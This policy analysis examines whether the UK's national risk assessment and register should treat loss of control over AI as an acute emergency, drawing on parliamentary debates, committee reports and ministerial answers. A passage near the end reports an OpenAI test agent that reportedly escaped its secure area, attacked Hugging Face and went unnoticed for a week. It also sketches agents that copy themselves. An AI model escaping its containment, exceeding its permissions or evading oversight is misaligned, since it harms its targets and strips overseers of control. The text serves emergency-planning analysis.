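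The summit did not change the risk register or its method. The declaration did not mention national risk assessments, though it said countries could classify AI risks according to their own circumstances and laws. The UK continued to treat AI as a chronic risk, including in the separate analysis of chronic risks it published in 2025. None of the institute's three functions was to write or score scenarios for the NSRA. Its tests could show whether a model could help with a cyber attack, but to turn such a result into an NSRA entry, someone would still have to judge who might use the model, how well defences would hold and how much damage would follow.

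### The Lords committee's case for different priorities

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) concluded that ministers had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee, which had heard from 41 expert witnesses, was optimistic about the technology and feared that the UK would miss economic opportunities, fall behind other countries and come to depend on foreign companies for an essential technology. It also warned that some organisations might have an interest in exaggerating or playing down the risks, and that large developers might use safety rules to shut out competitors.

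On existential risk, the committee relied partly on the gap between current models and systems that might threaten humanity. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute called current capabilities "meaningfully different" from those such a threat would require. Even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worries much more about the long-term danger, told the committee that large language models were only a piece of the puzzle and could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. But he could not say with any certainty that fixing these shortcomings would take more than 20 years.

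The committee was also concerned about more immediate problems. Criminals were already using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Lyric Jain, who ran a company that counters disinformation, estimated that Russia's online campaign during the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce similar material for $1,000. Ministers have limited time and staff, so the committee's concern about distraction was reasonable.

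The committee judged it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not do so within ten. It gave no percentages, but the 2023 register included a standard scale used by intelligence analysts, on which "almost certain" means 95–100% and "highly likely" means 80–90%. On that scale, the committee's judgement would allow up to a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe within three years and a 10–20% chance within ten. The committee probably meant much less than that, since it also called the likelihood a "remote chance", which means 0–5% on the same scale. But even a 2% chance over five years would score 3 out of 5 for likelihood in the register. Such a verbal judgement is too imprecise to show that the government can safely leave a risk out of the register.

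The inquiry's focus on the next three years also shaped its result. Critics of the NSRA had asked officials to look at least 15 years ahead, so the committee could be right about the near future without contradicting those critics.

The committee was more worried about catastrophic risk, which it defined, following the register, as over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It thought a catastrophe on that scale unlikely within three years but would not rule it out. Its examples were the release of a biological or chemical agent, highly destructive cyber tools, and the sudden failure of AI in critical infrastructure. Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, confirmed that the more catastrophic AI risks, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning signs. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment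 of the technical routes to catastrophe and the signs to look for.

The committee also asked for a public AI risk register, preferably aligned with the NSRA. Its report showed how officials might begin one by sketching reasonable worst-case scenarios for four immediate dangers, including foreign interference that led to a long public dispute over the result of a national election. The scenarios were much less detailed than NSRA entries, but they suggest that the method can handle at least some AI risks. The committee and CLTR largely agreed on this point, despite their different views on existential risk.

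### The government's reply and Lord Strasburger's objection

Before the report came out, the government told the committee that the institute, the central risk function and the Cabinet Office were all working on AI and cyber risks. It declined to say whether it was expanding its safeguards. In April 2024 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), sent the government's formal reply with a letter agreeing that large language models would bring changes comparable to the invention of the internet. Baroness Stowell (2024), who chaired the committee, was pleased that the government shared the committee's view of the stakes and the overall approach, but she still had concerns. In a further letter in May, Donelan defended the government's "pro-innovation approach" as balanced.

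The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had come to power. Lord Vallance, now the science minister, responded for the government. As chief scientific adviser, he had criticised the NSRA's two-year outlook. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, objected that the committee had given existential risk only seven of its 259 paragraphs. In his speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), he said a three-year forecast was little comfort to people who hoped to live longer than that. He was also unhappy that the committee "hoped" concern about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better.

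His main argument was that even a very small probability of existential catastrophe justified paying to reduce it, because humanity would have no second chance. He quoted Lord Rees, who had compared such spending to buying fire insurance for a house. He then asked what the government was doing about the risk that humanity would lose control of AI systems and be wiped out by them.

The comparison is a good argument against ignoring the risk just because it is unlikely. It does not show how much to spend, because there is no record of AI catastrophes like the one for house fires. The committee had said that the government had a duty to "monitor all eventualities", so it was not proposing to ignore the risk either. The disagreement was over whether monitoring was enough or whether the government should already be paying for prevention.

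## Chronic risk or emergency: the dispute in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the dispute had narrowed to whether the government should plan for a loss of control over AI as an emergency, as it does for a pandemic or a national power cut. The government kept AI among the chronic risks. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that the science department covered loss of control in its own risk register.

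### The official position

The 2025 register called AI a chronic risk, and the Cabinet Office gave the details that July in the *Chronic risks analysis*, written with the Government Office for Science. For each risk, they reviewed the literature, used existing scenarios or held workshops to explore how the risk might develop, and mapped its links with other risks. The analysis also includes an exercise in which businesses and emergency planners combine several chronic risks into one scenario and follow it from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond. Critics of the NSRA had asked for a horizon of about that length, but the AI chapter gives no dates for its "longer-term uncertainties".

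That chapter is four pages long and concentrates on frontier AI. It covers biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and a possible arms race between countries. A diagram links AI to two kinds of acute risk, because criminals or hostile states might use it to design biological weapons or carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks. The chapter does not mention loss of control. The nearest it comes is a remark that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. The omission is strange because the chapter cites the Government Office for Science's own 2023 study, which discussed loss of control and human extinction at length. The chapter cites the study only to support a sentence about what AI systems can do.

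The omission affects what departments plan for. They must show how chronic risks worsen the acute events they are responsible for, so the people who plan for cyber attacks can take AI-assisted hacking into account. Loss of control had no acute entry, and the chapter on AI gave departments no reason to consider it.

Members of both Houses asked about the gap. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government had assessed how superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, might affect national security. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, replied that the possibility of such systems "must be taken seriously" and that AISI was building an evidence base on the risks, including loss of control. She did not say whether anyone had carried out an assessment (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

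Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, gave a more informative answer on 25 February 2026 to an MP who had asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jarvis said that the government kept all the register's risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had an AI Risk Register covering "the full spectrum of AI risks", including loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say whether the public National Risk Register would include them too.

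### The case for a separate register

There are good reasons to leave this work to DSIT. AISI is part of the department, so the people who test frontier models can help write the scenarios and revise them when a new model changes the risks. A specialist register can also include both slow and sudden versions of the same danger, which the matrix of acute risks cannot. And DSIT can take most of the measures that would prevent a loss of control, such as testing models and negotiating with developers, whereas fire services and hospitals cannot influence how companies train their models.

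Ministers make a similar argument about risks in general. Dame Angela Eagle, the security minister, defended the role of departments before the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She said that the people who knew a sector best should think about its emergencies, and that a separate agency would have to prepare for everything "without having any of the specialist knowledge". Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office official who had defended the two-year assessment period in 2021, said at the same session that he thought people would treat resilience as somebody else's job if the government ran it separately from their ordinary work.

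That second point can also be used to argue against the arrangement for AI. Electricity companies and local authorities plan from the National Risk Register and its accompanying guidance. If loss of control appears only in an unpublished DSIT document, they may reasonably conclude that someone else is responsible for it.

Outsiders also cannot judge the scenarios. Jarvis did not say how severe they were, what period they covered, whether anyone had estimated their likelihood, or whether independent experts had challenged them. He also did not say whether the Cabinet Office used them when it set national planning assumptions. Unlike the NSRA, DSIT's register has no public version, though it could be the basis for the public AI risk register that a Lords committee requested in 2024.

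Parts of an analysis of loss of control may be too sensitive to publish, particularly if they describe how a system could escape its developer's safeguards. The government has already handled a similar problem in the *Chronic risks analysis*, which lists among its risks end-to-end encryption, a method that stops anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message. The document has no chapter on encryption, only a note that analysis of the impacts is under review. Officials could have listed loss of control in the same way, which would at least have shown planners that the government took it seriously enough to study.

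### The debates of January 2026

Peers held two short debates on advanced AI in January 2026. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, had helped several of the speakers. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first, on 8 January, by citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent companies from developing it in the UK, and to seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He feared there might be only five years to act.

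Lord Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do. Baroness Foster wanted to see the government's risk analysis and its plan for acting on it. Baroness Kidron was more worried about dependence on a few foreign suppliers. She argued that AI would escape control because people had built systems in which nobody was responsible and "no one can intervene in time".

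Baroness Bennett doubted that current methods would lead to human-level AI. She worried about what would happen to public services that relied on AI when the power failed. She described a blackout in Berlin that had cut power to 45,000 households and four hospitals a few days earlier, and pointed out that an AI flood-warning service on trial in Northumberland would need electricity and working data networks. Emergency planners could examine that kind of failure now, whatever they think about superintelligence.

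Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. He said the government was also preparing for the possibility of rapid progress in AI. He warned that without a shared scientific understanding, ministers might underreact to threats or hold back innovation unnecessarily. This is a fair reason to fund research but a weaker one for delaying emergency plans, because the government routinely plans for events it does not fully understand, such as a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen.

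The debate on 29 January was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who proposed it, quoted AISI's statement that unintended behaviour by AI could in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Foster asked the minister to formally acknowledge the risk of extinction as a national security priority. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought a moratorium was impossible in the short term and wanted companies to report to the government on their research. Her advice was to "organise before we have to engage in expensive recovery".

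Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, also thought nobody could enforce a moratorium. He pointed out that AISI tests models only by voluntary agreement with their developers, and suggested giving the institute legal powers. Lord Markham objected that a ban would bind Western countries while North Korea or a terrorist group carried on, although he supported spending heavily on tests and research into "kill switches".

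Baroness Lloyd answered that AISI tracked the abilities an AI system would need to evade human control and shared its evidence with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies. She did not take up Baroness Foster's request. Three days earlier, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she had told the House that the government would "remain vigilant" and prepare for rapid advances.

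Nobody in either debate mentioned the risk register. The peers wanted to stop or regulate the development of superintelligence, and ministers also focused on prevention in their replies, so the debates hardly covered what the government would do if prevention failed. Formal recognition as a national security priority might bring more money and attention, but officials would still need to write a scenario and decide who would do what.

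Lord Leong addressed the subject more directly on 3 February, when he told peers that AISI tested models against "clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He did not say what would happen if a model crossed one. He said some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, while Lord Ranger said most experts expected this between 2040 and 2045, if at all. If 2030 is plausible, the old objection that the NSRA does not look far enough ahead is weaker, because 2030 is within the five-year period for accidents.

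### The July 2026 register

The government added seven risks to the National Risk Register on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) named five of them: interference in the democratic process; cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems; and "digital resilience failure". None of the five is a loss-of-control scenario. The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber risks to AI's rapidly increasing sophistication and spread, and Defence Online (2026), a trade publication, also described AI as accelerating cyber attacks.

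These additions changed the risk assessment itself and are relevant to AI. A planner at a water company now has a cyber attack on water infrastructure to prepare for, and much of that preparation would help whether a person or an autonomous system carried out the attack. Digital resilience failure may be the more useful of the new entries. The government based it partly on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update, not an attack, disabled computers around the world. An AI system that many organisations relied on could fail in a similar way.

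The other announcements that day were about preparing for emergencies rather than assessing risks. In 2027 the government will hold its largest home defence exercise in decades, to practise for hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. It also began consulting on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergency planning.

Hargreaves told the Lords committee two days later that officials were looking at one gap in that law. A business can make a decision that is sensible for itself but might lead to an emergency for everyone else. The government was considering whether it needed power to step in beforehand. Neither he nor Eagle applied this concern to AI developers, and AI came up in the hearing only as a cyber threat. But releasing a model that the company cannot reliably control would be an obvious case of such a decision.

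### Would it fit the method?

Several peers quoted high probabilities of disaster. Lord Fairfax cited an estimate by the head of the AI company Anthropic of a 10–25% chance that AI would destroy humanity, and Lord Strasburger spoke of 5–20%. The likelihood score depends on the period covered, but neither peer gave one. The table shows how the bands in the 2025 register would score a 10% chance spread evenly over each of three periods.

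| Period for the 10% chance | Chance within five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.1% | 4 |
| 20 years | 2.6% | 3 |
| 100 years | 0.5% | 2 |

The impact score would be 5 in every case. Even the lowest of these figures is about 0.1% a year, roughly 100 times the 1-in-100,000 threshold for entering the NSRA. An assessor could exclude extinction on likelihood alone only by believing that its chance over a century was below about 0.1%. That level of confidence is hard to justify for a technology with no precedent.

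An assessor could more reasonably object to the evidence, since the opinions of company executives are a poor basis for a score. In a briefing for peers, the House of Lords Library noted AISI's finding that some abilities needed to evade human control were improving. But nobody knew how quickly they would improve or whether AI systems would use them, and experts disagreed about when, if ever, loss of control would become a significant risk. Officials could keep the risk "under review" because of this uncertainty, but ministers have not given that as the reason loss of control has no entry.

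A reasonable worst-case scenario need not involve extinction, however, and better evidence for a smaller event emerged within days of the new register. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described how an autonomous agent that OpenAI was testing escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent had reportedly been out for a week before OpenAI realised. Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack, and another company, Modal, knew of attempts to compromise its users.

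The damage was far too small to qualify for the NSRA, but in form the incident was an acute event rather than a chronic one. A department could build a scenario from it by assuming a more capable agent, an electricity network as the target and slower defenders.

The department would then face two difficulties with the method. The first is that the NSRA assesses accidents and attacks differently. An AI agent that breaks into a network without anyone telling it to looks like an attack to the victim and an accident to the developer. The accident method seems the better fit, since there is no human attacker whose intentions the intelligence agencies could study. It would also let assessors look ahead five years instead of two.

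The other difficulty is the rule that a new entry must add something to the list. A blackout caused by an AI agent would have much the same consequences as one caused by foreign hackers, so the steering group might reject it as a duplicate. But the response would be partly different, because officials would have to identify the model responsible, get its developer or a cloud computing company, possibly in another country, to shut it down, and check that it had not left copies of itself elsewhere. General plans for power cuts do not cover these steps. The government could add them to its existing plans for cyber attacks without creating a new entry, but it would first have to recognise that they were needed.

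The incident strengthened the political campaign for recognition. By the end of July, more than 125 parliamentarians supported a call for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence and security think tank, a peer retiring from the House of Lords compared the threat in scale to nuclear war. Baroness Berger, who was leading the call, welcomed the new prime minister's decision to appoint an AI minister who would attend cabinet. The appointment raised AI's standing in government but did not change the risk assessment.

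### The National Resilience Committee's report

The House of Lords had meanwhile set up another committee on national emergencies, five years after its first. In *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, the National Resilience Committee called the government complacent and the country underprepared. It complained that most plans still dealt with one emergency at a time and not with a "polycrisis", in which several happen at once or set each other off. The 2021 committee had made a similar complaint.

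The report's summary mentions AI only briefly, quoting the head of MI5 as saying that it is "supercharging" risks from cyber attacks to biological weapons. These are risks from people using AI as a tool. The committee's main recommendations, listed in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), include stronger cyber regulation and more domestic expertise in emerging technologies, but none concerns loss of control over AI.

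Some of the committee's more general proposals would change the risk assessment if the government accepted them. Williams (2026) noted in *Are we ready?*, an account of the report for the consultancy SAMI, that the committee wanted both the NSRA and the public register to include scenarios in which risks interact. The committee also urged the government not to treat emerging threats as distant or hypothetical. It wanted officials to include such threats, once identified, in national risk assessments, plans and exercises, and to adapt their preparations as the threats developed.

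The committee did not apply this advice to loss of control, but the advice closely fits that risk. DSIT has identified the risk and written scenarios for it, so the next step would be to include those scenarios in the national assessment and test them in an exercise. Ministers could reply that there is still too little evidence to score the risk, but that would be a weaker argument against an exercise, which needs only a plausible scenario and the people who would have to respond.

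The committee also wanted a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a senior official, the Chief Resilience Officer. That official might be able to ask DSIT what its register contained and press the Cabinet Office to use it. Eagle had argued against a dedicated minister in July, saying that her own post, which covers terrorism and organised crime as well as resilience, made it easier to see how different risks were connected.
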